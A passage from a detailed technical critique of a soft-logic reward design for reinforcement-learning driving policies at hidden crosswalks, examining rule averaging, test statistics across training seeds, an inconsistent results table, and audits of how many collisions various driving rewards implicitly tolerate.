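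The difference grows when one condition is doubtful. If the paint on the crosswalk has faded and its confidence falls from 0.8 to 0.3, the average is still 0.84, while the minimum is 0.30 and the product 0.27. The average stays high because three of the five conditions are certain almost by definition. In a longer rule, the doubtful condition would affect the average even less.

Averaging arguably suits a safety rule, because a car should be careful near something that may be a crosswalk, and the average keeps the weight high even if the detection is uncertain. But the speed rules use the same average. If the confidence that a crosswalk is clear is only 0.2, the speed rule would still get (1 + 0.8 + 1 + 0.2)/4 = 0.75, compared with 0.20 under the minimum. Averaging the safety rules and taking the minimum for the speed rules would be more cautious, and PyReason lets a designer choose a different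 function for each rule.

In practice, a threshold probably limits how much a doubtful condition can count. According to PyReason's *Rules*, the engine calls the averaging function only after every condition of a rule is satisfied, and a condition written without bounds is satisfied only at [1, 1], which means complete certainty. The paper gives the driving rules without bounds. As written, they would almost never fire on a neural network's output, so the team presumably set lower thresholds.

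A plot of one test drive supports this. All three safety rules stay at zero on the open road, whereas a plain average would give the pedestrian-ahead rule at least 0.25 just because the car is a vehicle. In PyReason, the conclusion of a rule that hasn't fired is normally unknown, with the interval [0, 1], whose midpoint is 0.5, so getting zero also requires a decision outside the averaging formula.

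A threshold brings back some of the hard switching that soft logic was supposed to remove. If each condition needs at least 0.5, the pedestrian-on-crosswalk rule has a value of 0 when the confidence in the pedestrian is 0.49 and 0.84 when it is 0.51. Whenever the rule fires, its value is between 0.83 and 1. Most of the variation in the weights would then come from the number of rules that hold, and little from the soft truth values. Asodia and colleagues report pronounced fluctuations in the weights near the crosswalk as pedestrians enter and leave it.

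If the team used PyReason's built-in averaging code unchanged, another odd consequence is that a second pedestrian on the crosswalk could make safety count slightly less, because the code averages over every entity that satisfies a condition. With one pedestrian on the crosswalk at 0.85, the rule is worth 0.95. Adding a second at 0.55 lowers it to (1 + 0.85 + 0.55 + 1 + 1)/5 = 0.88.

Taking the maximum avoids this problem between the variants of the hidden-crosswalk rule, but PyReason doesn't do this by default. According to its *Settings*, it intersects a new interval for the same conclusion with the old one. If the van on the right gives [0.89, 0.99] and a faint car on the left gives [0.80, 0.88], the intervals don't overlap. PyReason treats this as a contradiction and resets the conclusion to unknown, so two vehicles hiding the crossing would count for less than one vehicle alone. Asodia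 and colleagues would have had to change this setting or combine the variants some other way to get the maximum they describe.

### An interval that does almost nothing

The 5 per cent margins might look like a treatment of uncertainty, but they cancel out:

$$\frac{0.95\,\hat\tau + 1.05\,\hat\tau}{2} = \hat\tau$$

After averaging, the midpoint of a rule's interval equals the average of the original confidences, so the weights would be the same without the intervals. There is a small exception near certainty, because PyReason caps a rule's upper bound at 1. If every condition has confidence 1, the interval becomes [0.95, 1] and the rule's value is 0.975 instead of 1.

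The intervals are also wider for confident detections than for doubtful ones, although intervals meant to express uncertainty should be narrower when the detection is confident. A detection at 0.9 gets an interval 0.09 wide, and one at 0.3 gets an interval 0.03 wide.

Wide intervals could be useful when a van hides part of a crossing. The car can't tell whether anyone is behind the van, and PyReason can represent this uncertainty as [0, 1]. A cautious reward could use the upper bound, 1, for "a pedestrian may be here" and the lower bound, 0, for "the crossing is clear". Using the midpoint would set both to 0.5 and lose this distinction.

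### When is a crosswalk clear?

In their text, Asodia and colleagues assert the predicate IsClear when a crosswalk contains no pedestrians, but their table of predicates defines it as "clear of occlusions". The two definitions give opposite answers at a hidden crossing with nobody in sight. The next table uses the confidences from the worked scene and lists the speed weight before the safety weight.

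| Scene | Clear = no pedestrians | Clear = nothing hides it |
|---|---|---|
| Van hides part of the crossing, nobody on it in view | 0.32 / 0.31 | 0 / 0.31 |
| Crossing fully in view, pedestrian at its edge | 0 / 0.32 | 0.32 / 0.32 |

If "clear" means no pedestrians, the van activates a safety rule, but the apparently empty crossing also activates a speed rule that offsets much of the safety rule's effect. If "clear" means that nothing hides the crossing, the speed rule correctly stays off beside the van but wrongly activates at an open crossing where a person is walking across in full view. Requiring both conditions would make the speed weight zero in both scenes.

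The recorded drive suggests that the program used the first meaning. Confidence in the clear-crosswalk rules rose as the car approached a crosswalk that other vehicles blocked from view, and later moved up and down as pedestrians entered and left.

The question behind this ambiguity is what to conclude when the camera sees nothing. Under negation as failure, a system treats a statement as false if it can't prove it true. artint.info's *Complete Knowledge Assumption* calls the underlying principle the closed-world assumption, and notes that it requires knowledge of everything relevant about the world. A train timetable meets this requirement well enough, since an unlisted train probably doesn't run, but a camera facing a parked van doesn't, because a pedestrian could be behind the van.

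Asodia and colleagues write that PyReason uses negation as failure, but Aditya and colleagues designed it so that anything not stated starts out as unknown. The two can be reconciled, because PyReason's source code includes an option to treat chosen predicates as false when they are unknown. The driving system also has explicit predicates for absence (IsClear, NoCrosswalk and EmptyLane). These make the rules easier to write, but the program still has to infer absence from finding nothing in an image.

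The problem is worst when the van hides the crosswalk completely. The network then finds no crosswalk pixels, so the hidden-crosswalk rule has no entity A to apply to. If the van is parked outside the car's lane, NoCrosswalk and EmptyLane can both hold. The open-road rule would then set the speed weight to a third and leave the safety weight at zero. A fully hidden crossing would get the same weights as an open road, although the weights favour caution when a few stripes remain visible.

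### Nobody remembers the pedestrian

In one version of the test scenario, a pedestrian is briefly visible before the parked vehicle hides them, and then steps out as the car arrives. A human driver would remember the person and slow down. No predicate in the soft-logic reward records that a pedestrian was recently visible. The risk-factor switch did have a history factor, although its warning lasted only one step.

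The engine could express such a rule, because Aditya and colleagues built in delays that let a condition at one time step change a conclusion several steps later. A designer could write "if a pedestrian was beside a vehicle and has disappeared, prioritise safety for the next three seconds". *Lattice Annotated Temporal (LAT) Logic for Non-Markovian Reasoning* (2025) extends this part of PyReason for situations where the present state alone doesn't determine what happens next. It reports a 26 per cent higher win rate for agents trained with the engine as a simulator, and attributes the gain to richer dependencies over time.

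Adding the rule to the reward wouldn't be enough, though. The policy receives one image at a time, and an image of a van with a pedestrian behind it looks the same whether or not that pedestrian was visible two seconds earlier. The reward would differ between the two cases, but without a memory the policy couldn't tell them apart, so the difference would look like noise. The program would also have to recognise the same person from one image to the next, but the clustering starts afresh each time.

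### What the policy sees

The policy's input is a scene vector, a list of 2,048 numbers computed from the image. It never receives the rules or the weights. Part of the scene vector comes from hyperdimensional computing, which represents symbols as long random vectors called hypervectors. The system draws one for each of six classes (pedestrian, vehicle, truck, road, crosswalk and sidewalk), one for each of three directions (left, right and below), and one for each cell of a 16 by 16 grid over the image. Two random vectors of this length are almost perpendicular, with a typical cosine of about $1/\sqrt{2048} \approx 0.02$, so different symbols are easy to distinguish.

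Two operations build descriptions out of these symbols. Binding, written $\otimes$, combines vectors into a new one that resembles none of them. Binding "crosswalk", "below" and "pedestrian" thus encodes "there is a crosswalk below the pedestrian". Bundling, written $\oplus$, adds vectors, and the sum still resembles each of its parts. The vector for entity $i$ is

$$E_i = (C_i \otimes N_i \otimes S_i) \oplus F_i$$

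where $C_i$ encodes its class, $N_i$ its neighbours and $S_i$ the grid cells that it covers. $F_i$ contains ordinary image features, amplified around the entity. The scene vector is the weighted sum of all the entity vectors. A pedestrian on the road or crosswalk has weight 1, a truck 0.75, and a car or a pedestrian on the sidewalk 0.5. Trucks rank above cars because they hide more. An earlier use of such vectors, for recognising places, weighted entities by size, which would have put every van above every pedestrian.

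The vector gives the policy much of the context that the reward depends on. A policy can't learn to slow down for a crosswalk if its input doesn't show one. But there is no symbol for "hides", so the policy has to work out from the image features and the positions of the van and the crosswalk that part of the crossing is out of view.

After training, the car needs the segmentation network, the scene vector and the policy, but not PyReason or the rules. Asodia and colleagues computed the weights during the recorded drive only so that they could analyse it afterwards. Those values show what the reward would have favoured at each moment, but they can't establish why the policy braked. Correcting the definition of IsClear would take one line in the rule base, but the car would drive as before until somebody retrained the policy.

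## What the simulator tests of soft-logic weights found

Asodia and colleagues trained one policy with the soft-logic reward and another with their earlier risk-factor switch, then tested both on the approach to a hidden crossing in CARLA. In 600 test episodes each, the soft-logic policy had 18 collisions and the switch policy had 35. A difference that large would rarely come from luck in the test episodes, but it could come from luck in training. The experiment also doesn't show whether the rules helped because of the knowledge in them or because they happened to balance safety and speed better.

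### One road, six settings

The car starts at one end of a road and has to reach the other using only brake and throttle. A stationary vehicle hides a crosswalk on the way, and a pedestrian steps onto the crosswalk as the car approaches. The stationary vehicle is a large van that hides the pedestrian completely in the full-occlusion settings, and a smaller vehicle that leaves part of the pedestrian visible in the partial-occlusion settings.

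Light traffic has 10 pedestrians. Medium traffic has 25, of whom 20 per cent run and 20 per cent cross unexpectedly, and dense traffic has 50, of whom 40 per cent run and 40 per cent cross unexpectedly. The runners move at 6 km/h, which is only a brisk walk for an adult. At that speed a person takes about two seconds to cross a 3.5-metre lane, and a child sprinting twice as fast would take about one.

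Each policy drove 100 episodes in each of six settings, which combined two levels of occlusion with three levels of traffic. The table gives the percentage of episodes with a collision, first for partial and then for full occlusion. The last column gives the range of the average gap, in metres, that the car left when it stopped. Policies with only one speed rule had the open-road rule, and those with only one safety rule had the rule for a pedestrian ahead.

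| Reward | Light | Medium | Dense | Gap (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-factor switch | 2 / 3 | 5 / 5 | 9 / 11 | 3.83–4.21 |
| All six rules | 1 / 1 | 3 / 5 | 3 / 5 | 3.15–4.15 |
| Three speed rules, one safety rule | 91 / 89 | 97 / 95 | 98 / 97 | 0.85–1.28 |
| One speed rule, three safety rules | 8 / 2 | 3 / 3 | 6 / 4 | 5.89–6.36 |
| One speed rule, one safety rule | 6 / 9 | 12 / 10 | 21 / 12 | 2.06–4.12 |

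The soft-logic policy with the full rule set had its largest advantage over the switch policy in dense traffic, with collision rates of 3 and 5 per cent compared with 9 and 11 per cent. In medium traffic with the pedestrian fully hidden, both policies had a collision rate of 5 per cent. The switch policy left the larger average gap in four of the six settings, so the soft-logic policy didn't avoid collisions by stopping farther away.

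Asodia and colleagues also measured impact speeds, near misses and needless braking, but they report these only for a comparison of policy inputs. The paper therefore doesn't show whether the switch policy's extra collisions were bumps at walking pace or serious crashes.

### Luck in the test episodes

A confidence interval shows which true collision rates are compatible with a count. The Wilson interval suits rare events, because the simpler textbook formula would give a range that extends below zero for one collision in 100 episodes. If $\hat p$ is the observed rate and $n$ the number of episodes, the 95 per cent interval is

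$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}, \qquad z = 1.96$$

| Collision rate (95% interval) | All six rules | Risk-factor switch |
|---|---|---|
| Dense traffic, partial occlusion | 3% (1.0–8.5) | 9% (4.8–16.2) |
| Dense traffic, full occlusion | 5% (2.2–11.2) | 11% (6.3–18.6) |
| All six settings together | 3.0% (1.9–4.7) | 5.8% (4.2–8.0) |

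No single setting has enough episodes to separate the two policies, but the pooled results narrowly do. The soft-logic policy's pooled collision rate is 2.8 percentage points lower than the switch policy's, with an interval from about 0.5 to 5.2. If both policies had the same true rate, a difference this large would occur about one time in forty. Most of the difference comes from dense traffic, where the soft-logic policy had 8 collisions in 200 episodes and the switch policy had 20. In the other four settings combined, the counts were 10 and 15 in 400, a difference that could easily be chance.

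Repeating the test with the same two policies would give somewhat different counts. *Beyond Infraction Scores* (2026), which evaluates driving policies at the limits of what they can handle, notes that CARLA's outcomes can differ between runs even with the same traffic seed, the number that fixes the simulator's random choices about traffic. The intervals cover this kind of variation.

### Luck in training

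Wilson intervals computed from one policy's episodes don't cover variation between training runs. Training starts from a network with random parameters and tries out random actions, so two runs of the same program with different seeds produce different policies, and one may brake well while the other brakes badly. Six hundred episodes with one policy show how well that policy drives, but give very little evidence of how well the next one would. *Reverse to Advance* (2026), a study of robot arms, makes the same distinction and reports results for three training seeds separately from its Wilson intervals.

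Asodia and colleagues report no seeds and no number of training runs. Their tables read as the record of one policy per reward.

Retraining with a different random seed can change the results substantially. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017) ran TRPO, the predecessor of PPO, ten times on a simulated running task, changing only the seed. Averaged in two groups of five, the runs gave significantly different learning curves (p = 0.0016), although the algorithm was the same. In driving, *Scenario-Based Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Automated Driving Decision Making* (2025) trained four algorithms with ten seeds each, and PPO was one of the two that gave inconsistent results.

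A few extra runs may not settle the matter either. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) says five runs are too few for strong claims in almost all cases. *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, compared results from 3 and 20 seeds. With three seeds, the ranking of the methods was unclear. On two tasks, the first three runs happened to give similar results, which the next 17 contradicted.

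The gap between 18 and 35 collisions could arise by chance even if the two rewards are equally good. Suppose retraining with either one shifts the true collision rate by a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points, a number invented for this example because nobody has published it for these rewards. Including luck in the test episodes, the difference between two trained policies would have a standard deviation of about 2.4 points, and a difference of at least 2.8 points would occur about one time in four. Testing each policy for 6,000 episodes instead of 600 would only reduce this to about one time in five, so only more training runs would help much.

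The group's earlier work gives another reason for caution. In the revised version of their offline paper, Asodia and colleagues trained three algorithms on the same recordings with the same switch reward. They tested them at nearly the same crossing, except that 30 per cent of pedestrians in dense traffic crossed unexpectedly instead of 40. BPPO had 35 collisions in 600 episodes and IQL had 13. CQL had 6, but it ran out of time in 148 episodes. Changing the learning algorithm changed the collision count more than changing the reward did in the later paper. IQL with the supposedly brittle switch had fewer collisions than PPO with soft logic, but it ran out of time in 11 episodes, while PPO never did.

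Reporting each training run separately would have made the comparison much easier to judge. *MOVER* (2026), a study of driving policies in CARLA, does this, using 220 routes for each seed. One of its comparison methods completed 78.18 per cent of the routes with the first seed and 75.91 per cent with the second.

### Fewer rules, fewer collisions

The most informative result came from a policy that had all three speed rules but only one safety rule, the one for a pedestrian ahead. Without the rules for a pedestrian on the crosswalk and for a hidden crosswalk, it collided in 567 of 600 episodes. A policy that never braked would probably do about as badly, since a pedestrian steps out in front of the car in every episode.

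The loss of safety knowledge in the two missing rules can't by itself explain why the policy failed. When Asodia and colleagues also removed the two speed rules about clear crosswalks, collisions fell from 567 to 70, and the success rate was between 79 and 94 per cent. The resulting policy had the same single safety rule as the failed one and fewer rules overall.

The van and pedestrian example from the previous section suggests an explanation. The next table lists the speed weight first and the safety weight second. It uses the same invented confidences, sets every coefficient to 1, and counts each removed rule as zero.

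| Rules kept | On the kerb | Steps out | In front of the car |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six | 0.32 / 0.31 | 0 / 0.63 | 0 / 0.95 |
| Three speed, one safety | 0.32 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0.32 |
| One speed, three safety | 0 / 0.31 | 0 / 0.63 | 0 / 0.95 |
| One speed, one safety | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0.32 |

With three speed rules and one safety rule, the car beside the van is rewarded for speed but not for safety. The safety weight stays at zero until the pedestrian is directly in front of the car, when it is probably too late to brake. Removing the clear-crosswalk rules ends the reward for driving fast near a crosswalk, which apparently prevents most of the collisions even though it adds no reward for caution around pedestrians. The balance between the weights therefore seems to matter at least as much as the knowledge in the rules.

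The weights explain the direction of this result better than its size. If a collision ends the episode, as it usually does in such tests, the car loses the speed reward it could have earned on the open road beyond the crossing. A policy that stopped for a few seconds and then drove on would probably have scored higher, even under the lopsided reward. PPO may have settled on a bad policy in that run, and a second run could show whether it would do so again.

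Removing rules takes away knowledge and also lowers the maximum safety weight, from 1 with three safety rules to a third with one, unless the team adjusted the coefficients to compensate. A cleaner experiment would keep only the pedestrian-ahead rule and triple its coefficient, which would restore the maximum weight but not the missing knowledge. If the policy still collided in 95 per cent of episodes, the missing knowledge would explain the collisions better than the lower weight.

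### The policy that waited too long

With one speed rule and three safety rules, the policy collided in only 26 of 600 episodes and stopped about 6 metres short, but it often failed to arrive in time. This reward gives no credit for speed near a crosswalk, so a stopped car gains nothing immediately by setting off again.

Timeout rates under partial and full occlusion were 19 and 7 per cent in light traffic, 12 and 0 per cent in medium traffic, and 3 and 27 per cent in dense traffic. The figures for full occlusion in dense traffic can't all be right, because the rates for timeouts (27 per cent), successes (79 per cent) and collisions (4 per cent) add up to 110 per cent. A timeout rate of 17 per cent or a success rate of 69 per cent would fix the sum. Asodia and colleagues posted the paper as a preprint in February 2026, so a later version may correct the error.

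The error affects Asodia and colleagues' conclusion that this policy had its highest timeout rates in dense traffic. If the 27 should be 17, the highest rate is the 19 per cent in light traffic with a partly hidden pedestrian, which ought to be one of the easiest settings. An over-cautious policy might freeze more often when it can see somebody waiting, but the pattern reversed in dense traffic. These irregularities look more like quirks of one trained policy than a consistent effect of the rules.

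### No policy with fixed weights

Asodia and colleagues criticise "rigid" and "fixed" rewards but don't include one in their experiments. The only reward they test from outside the soft-logic family is the risk-factor switch, which also adapts to the scene. They don't test a policy trained on the same safety, speed and smoothness parts with constant weights, so their experiments don't show whether changing the weights from moment to moment is better than choosing two good values and keeping them fixed.

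Fixed weights might do quite well in this test because every episode takes place on a road with a hidden crossing. The argument against them is that no single balance suits both that kind of road and an empty street. Fixed weights that favor caution would slow the car somewhat on the approach, but the collision table doesn't count lost time unless the car exceeds the time limit. The safety penalty also grows as the car gets closer to a pedestrian, so the reward changes with the scene even when the weights are fixed.

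A fair comparison would need several pairs of constants, since one badly chosen pair is easy to beat. *Learning-based Autonomous Oversteer Control and Collision Avoidance* (2025) ran this kind of search for a car recovering from a skid. It changed one reward weight at a time, kept the other training settings fixed, and tested each policy for 100 episodes. Raising the safety weight from 0.8 to 1.2 lowered the success rate, and so did cutting the progress weight from 0.2 to 0.1. The original weights gave the best balance, with 81.8 per cent success.

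An especially useful comparison would fix the safety and speed weights at the averages that the soft-logic reward produced during training. A policy trained this way would have the same overall balance, but no rules would decide when to favor safety or speed. If it also had about 18 collisions, the timing of the weight changes would have contributed little.

Another useful control would change the weights without using any knowledge of the street. *Generating Realistic Safety-Critical Scenarios for Vehicle-Pedestrian Interactions* (2026) describes such a scheme for reinforcement learning in CARLA, with three weights for avoiding collisions, reaching the goal and keeping speed. The weights always add up to 1, and the program adjusts them after each episode according to how much each part contributed to the total reward, so that none dominates. If a policy trained this way did as well at the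 hidden crossing as one trained with logic-based weights, the predicates and rules would add little except readability.

### How much the scene vector contributed

The soft-logic paper introduced both the scene vector and the new reward. Asodia and colleagues tested the vector's symbols and image features separately and together, always with the full soft-logic reward. Percentages are again for partial and full occlusion, and the last column is the approximate mean reward at the end of training.

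| Policy input | Light | Medium | Dense | Collisions in 600 | Final reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image features only | 2 / 4 | 3 / 6 | 14 / 12 | 41 | 265 |
| Symbols only | 13 / 13 | 24 / 23 | 30 / 33 | 136 | 170 |
| Both, added | 1 / 1 | 3 / 5 | 3 / 5 | 18 | 270 |
| Both, multiplied | 2 / 2 | 3 / 3 | 4 / 5 | 19 | 265 |

Adding the symbols to the image features reduced the soft-logic policy's collisions from 41 to 18, while replacing the switch with soft logic reduced collisions from 35 to 18. So the new input helped at least as much as the new reward. With image features alone, the input from the group's earlier work, the soft-logic policy had slightly more collisions than the switch policy with the full scene vector. The soft-logic reward seems to need an input that lets the policy recognise the situations in which the weights change.

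These tests omit a fourth combination, the switch with image features only. Testing it would show whether the reward and the input help independently or only together. If it led to about 60 collisions, each improvement would prevent roughly 20 on its own. If it led to about 40, the soft-logic reward would not help a policy that sees only image features.

Both comparisons also rely on the same 18 collisions. Asodia and colleagues picked addition as the best way to combine the inputs, then reused its results in the comparison of rewards. If that training run happened to turn out well, it made both the scene vector and the reward look better.

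Choosing addition over multiplication was a judgement call. The two versions had almost the same number of collisions and no timeouts, but the multiplied version stopped about 5 to 6 metres away instead of 3 to 4. Asodia and colleagues call this excessively conservative and warn that it could disrupt traffic, though pedestrians might well prefer the extra distance.

The final rewards hardly reflect safety, though they are comparable here because all four policies trained on the same reward formula. Image features alone and the multiplied version both reached about 265, although the first had 41 collisions and the second had 19. A designer who watched only the training curve would have had no reason to prefer the safer policy. Collisions are so rare, or their weighted penalty is so small, that doubling them barely changes the average reward.

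### Unstable weights and a false start

Asodia and colleagues recorded one drive in dense traffic to see how the weights behave. The car accelerated, slowed for the crosswalk and stopped while people crossed, then briefly set off again with the crosswalk still occupied. A pedestrian in front of the car would notice a false start like this, but the collision rate counts it only if the car hits someone. In the earlier paper, Asodia and colleagues recorded a drive by the IQL policy trained with the switch, and that car waited until the crossing was completely clear, but one drive of each is not enough for a comparison.

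Asodia and colleagues warn that fluctuations in the weights near the crosswalk may make the control less smooth in real-time use. Any such effect would be indirect, because the trained car doesn't use the reward when it drives.

Fluctuations during training are a more plausible cause. Suppose the car has stopped 4 metres from a pedestrian and the segmentation briefly fails to detect that person. The crosswalk counts as clear, so the weights jump to about 0.32 for speed and 0.31 for safety, the same values as when the pedestrian stood on the kerb. With the constants assumed earlier, the speed with the highest immediate reward rises from zero to about 0.4 m/s. The policy would get a small reward for creeping towards somebody who is still on the crosswalk.

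## Auditing the trade-offs that the weights imply

Every weighted reward implies how much gain on its other terms offsets a collision. If a crash loses 10 points and each metre of progress earns 1, a policy that crashes every 100 metres still scores higher than one that stays parked. Anyone can calculate these trade-offs from the formula before training starts. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, did so for published driving rewards and found that most gave a crash a higher score than staying parked.

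### Eight checks for a reward

Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 papers from 2017 to 2020. They reconstructed the rewards of ten in detail, mostly by writing to the researchers, and developed eight checks.

| Check | What it looks for |
|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | Points for behaviour that should help, rather than for outcomes |
| Preference order | A drive that people agree is worse but that scores higher |
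| Indifference point | A collision risk that scores well but that people would reject |
| Loophole | Bad behaviour that a trained policy repeats because it earns points |
| Missing attribute | An outcome that matters but doesn't affect the score |
| Redundant attribute | An outcome that counts twice |
| Trial-and-error design | Weights tuned until one algorithm drove acceptably |
| Incomplete description | A paper that omits part of the reward, the discount factor, the time step or the conditions that end an episode |

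A reward that fails one of the first four checks has a definite flaw, while failing one of the last four is a warning.

Thirteen of the 19 papers rewarded behaviour such as passing other cars, steering straight or staying near the centre of the lane. These habits often help, but a penalty for changing lanes also discourages a car from moving away from an unpredictable pedestrian. All eight teams that described their design process tuned the reward by trial and error. Only one of the ten papers examined in detail fully described its learning problem.

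To check the preference order, Knox and colleagues compared a car that stays parked with one that drives well for half the route and then crashes. Seven of the nine rewards that allowed this comparison gave the crash the higher score, though one of the seven was for a racing game, where crashing matters less. With the original CARLA reward, they calculated 501 points for crashing halfway along a 1 km route and 0 for staying parked. Total collision damage reduced the score by 0.00002 points, which 0.02 millimetres of progress would offset.

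### How many collisions a reward accepts

The indifference point is the collision probability at which driving and staying parked have the same expected score. If $G_{\text{drive}}$, $G_{\text{parked}}$ and $G_{\text{crash}}$ are the total rewards for a successful drive, a parked car and a crash halfway, this probability is

$$q = \frac{G_{\text{drive}} - G_{\text{parked}}}{G_{\text{drive}} - G_{\text{crash}}}$$

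Any policy that crashes less often than $q$ scores better than not driving at all. In 2018, Isele and colleagues published a reward for crossing intersections that gives 1 point for arriving, −10 for a collision and −0.01 for every fifth of a second. Knox and colleagues estimated totals of 0.8 for a successful crossing, −1 for staying parked until time runs out, and −10.1 for a crash. The indifference point $q$ is therefore 1.8/10.9, or 16.5 per cent, so crashing in nearly one crossing out of six would be acceptable under this reward.

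Cai and colleagues designed the strictest of the nine rewards in 2019 for driving through crowds. Its indifference point is 3.8 per cent, or about one collision per kilometre. (The printed crash score of −516 is a slip. The accompanying formula gives about −2,342, which reproduces the result.) Knox and colleagues roughly estimate that legally drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17 crash about 2,000 times less often than that. The human figures include only collisions reported to the police, whereas a simulator can count every touch, but this would hardly explain a factor of 2,000.

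The indifference point doesn't predict how often a trained car will crash. All these rewards still score a successful drive above a crash, so training favors avoiding collisions when doing so loses little other reward. The low penalty for a crash matters when avoiding one takes time.

Designers have a practical reason to keep the penalty low. A policy that has just started learning crashes often, and a large penalty may teach it to stay parked. Knox and colleagues suggest starting from a policy that already drives reasonably well, or raising the penalty during training until it reaches its intended value.

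A 2024 review by Abouelazm and colleagues found that most rewards still summed their terms without weights and that none adapted to the driving context. The only method they found for validating a reward was this set of eight checks, and they considered it impractical to search by hand for every kind of bad behaviour a reward might encourage. They didn't repeat the comparison between crashing and staying parked, so their review doesn't show whether newer rewards do better.

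### The price of a collision under soft logic

Asodia and colleagues didn't report such an audit of the soft-logic reward, so the calculations below are new. They apply the checks to the published formulas, with assumed values for the missing constants.

A parked car scores exactly zero under this reward, because all three parts are zero at a standstill. Let $S$ be the total for a successful drive, $w$ the safety weight at the moment of impact, and $C$ the safety penalty at impact before weighting. If a crash halfway comes after the car has earned $S/2$, the indifference point is

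$$q = \frac{S}{S/2 + wC}$$

Asodia and colleagues report a mean reward of about 270 at the end of training. If that is the total for a typical drive, a crash scores below staying parked only when $wC$ exceeds 135. This requires $C$ to exceed 142 when the safety weight is 0.95, as in the earlier example with the pedestrian in front of the car, and 435 when the weight is 0.31 because only the hidden-crosswalk rule holds.

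Stricter standards require much larger penalties. For the indifference point to be one collision in 100 drives, $C$ would have to be about 28,000 at the higher weight and 87,000 at the lower one. On a 200-metre road, matching the drunk teenagers' rate of roughly one collision per 2,000 km would require a weighted penalty of about 2.7 million points, which would far outweigh every other part of the reward early in training.

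The paper's text gives no values for the discount factor, the rule coefficients or the constants in the reward components, so readers can't calculate the reward's real risk tolerance from it. Without these values, the text also fails the check for a complete description.

### The speed that the weights favour

The van example gave the speed with the highest immediate reward for one set of constants. The published formula gives it for any constants. Leaving out smoothness and the small constant $\epsilon$, the reward for one step at speed $v$ and distance $d$ from a pedestrian is

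$$r(v) = w_{\text{speed}}\,\mu v - w_{\text{safety}}\,\zeta\frac{v^2}{d}$$

where $\mu$ is the constant that the soft-logic paper writes as $\lambda$. Setting the derivative to zero gives the speed with the highest immediate reward:

$$w_{\text{speed}}\,\mu - \frac{2\,w_{\text{safety}}\,\zeta v}{d} = 0 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad v^* = \frac{w_{\text{speed}}\,\mu\, d}{2\,w_{\text{safety}}\,\zeta}$$

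The favoured speed is proportional to the distance, so the time to collision, $d/v^*$, is the same at every distance:

$$\frac{d}{v^*} = \frac{2\,w_{\text{safety}}\,\zeta}{w_{\text{speed}}\,\mu}$$

This makes the weights easier to judge, because most drivers have some sense of whether three seconds is too close. The table uses the constants assumed earlier, $\mu = 0.2$ and $\zeta = 1$, and gives speeds in metres per second.

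| Speed weight / safety weight | At 40 m | At 20 m | At 5 m | Time to collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.32 / 0.31 | 4.1 | 2.1 | 0.5 | 9.7 s |
| 0.32 / 0.10 | 12.8 | 6.4 | 1.6 | 3.1 s |
| 0.32 / 0.05 | 25.6 | 12.8 | 3.2 | 1.6 s |
| 0 / 0.63 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Car stays still |
| 0.32 / 0 | No limit | No limit | No limit | No minimum |

The top row is the van scene with every rule coefficient set to 1. Cutting the hidden-crosswalk rule's coefficient to a third gives roughly the second row, and cutting it to a sixth gives roughly the third row. In the third row, the favoured time to collision is below two seconds, the threshold Asodia and colleagues use for a near miss, so the immediate reward would be highest during a near miss. The bottom row is roughly what the policy that collided in 567 of 600 episodes would have faced beside the van.

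PPO maximises the sum of rewards over a whole drive, so the trained policy may not drive at the speeds that maximise the reward at each step. Each step's speed reward is proportional to the distance covered in that step, so with a constant weight and no discounting, slow and fast drives over the same road receive the same total speed reward. The incentive to drive faster comes from discounting, time limits and changes in the weights.

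### A collision that costs nothing

The safety weight also scales the collision penalty, so the penalty disappears when the weight is zero. If the segmentation misses a pedestrian and no safety rule fires, the car can hit that person in training without a collision penalty, even though the simulator's collision sensor registers the impact.

The rules may also fail just before impact, because they rely on the pixels below and beside the pedestrian. A level camera 1.4 metres above the road with a vertical field of view of 60 degrees shows no ground closer than 2.4 metres. The person's feet could leave the image as the car gets close, and the rules would then depend only on the pixels beside the person. Asodia and colleagues don't give the camera's height or angle, so it isn't clear how often this happens.

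A missed collision could still reduce the car's total reward indirectly if it ends the episode, because the car then loses the reward for the rest of the road. With the assumed constants and ten steps a second, 100 metres of open road are worth about 67 points. But the paper doesn't specify whether a collision ends the episode. If the episode continues, the car avoids even this loss.

The gated penalty also keeps the policy from learning to be cautious when the image is poor. Suppose the segmentation misses one pedestrian in 20 when the image is blurred. The policy can't easily see those people either, but it could learn that blurred crossings that look empty sometimes lead to a large penalty, and slow down at all of them. It can't learn this if hitting a pedestrian the segmentation missed carries no penalty.

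The simple repair is to take the collision penalty out of the weighted part:

$$r_t = -w_{\text{safety}}\,\frac{\zeta v_t^2}{d_t+\epsilon} + w_{\text{speed}}\,\mu v_t + g_{\text{smooth}} - \eta k_t$$

Every collision with a pedestrian now incurs a penalty of at least $\eta$ points, whatever the camera detected. The published formula doesn't penalise hitting the van, but the same term could, because the collision sensor also registers vehicles.

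The drawback of this repair is that the rules no longer control the whole trade-off. A reader can't tell from "if a pedestrian is on the crosswalk, prioritise safety" how many points are deducted for a collision, and the designer has to justify $\eta$ separately, perhaps with an indifference point. The policy also loses points for collisions that braking could no longer prevent. If someone steps out 5 metres ahead of a car travelling at 10 m/s, the car would need to brake at 10 m/s² to stop in time, even if it reacted instantly. The penalty can teach the policy to approach more slowly, but it makes learning noisier, and a large penalty could produce a policy that hardly moves. A strict priority for safety over speed would remove the need to choose a penalty, but it brings other difficulties.

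### Hints that leave the best policy unchanged

Reward shaping adds points that guide the policy during training, such as a small bonus for slowing down near a crosswalk. But the policy may learn to speed up and slow down repeatedly to collect the bonus. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) traces some well-known failures of this kind to the form of the added reward and shows how to avoid them.

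Their method gives every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential. When the car moves from state $s$ to state $s'$, it receives the extra reward

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Over a drive of $T$ steps, the potentials in between cancel:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t F(s_t,s_{t+1}) = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

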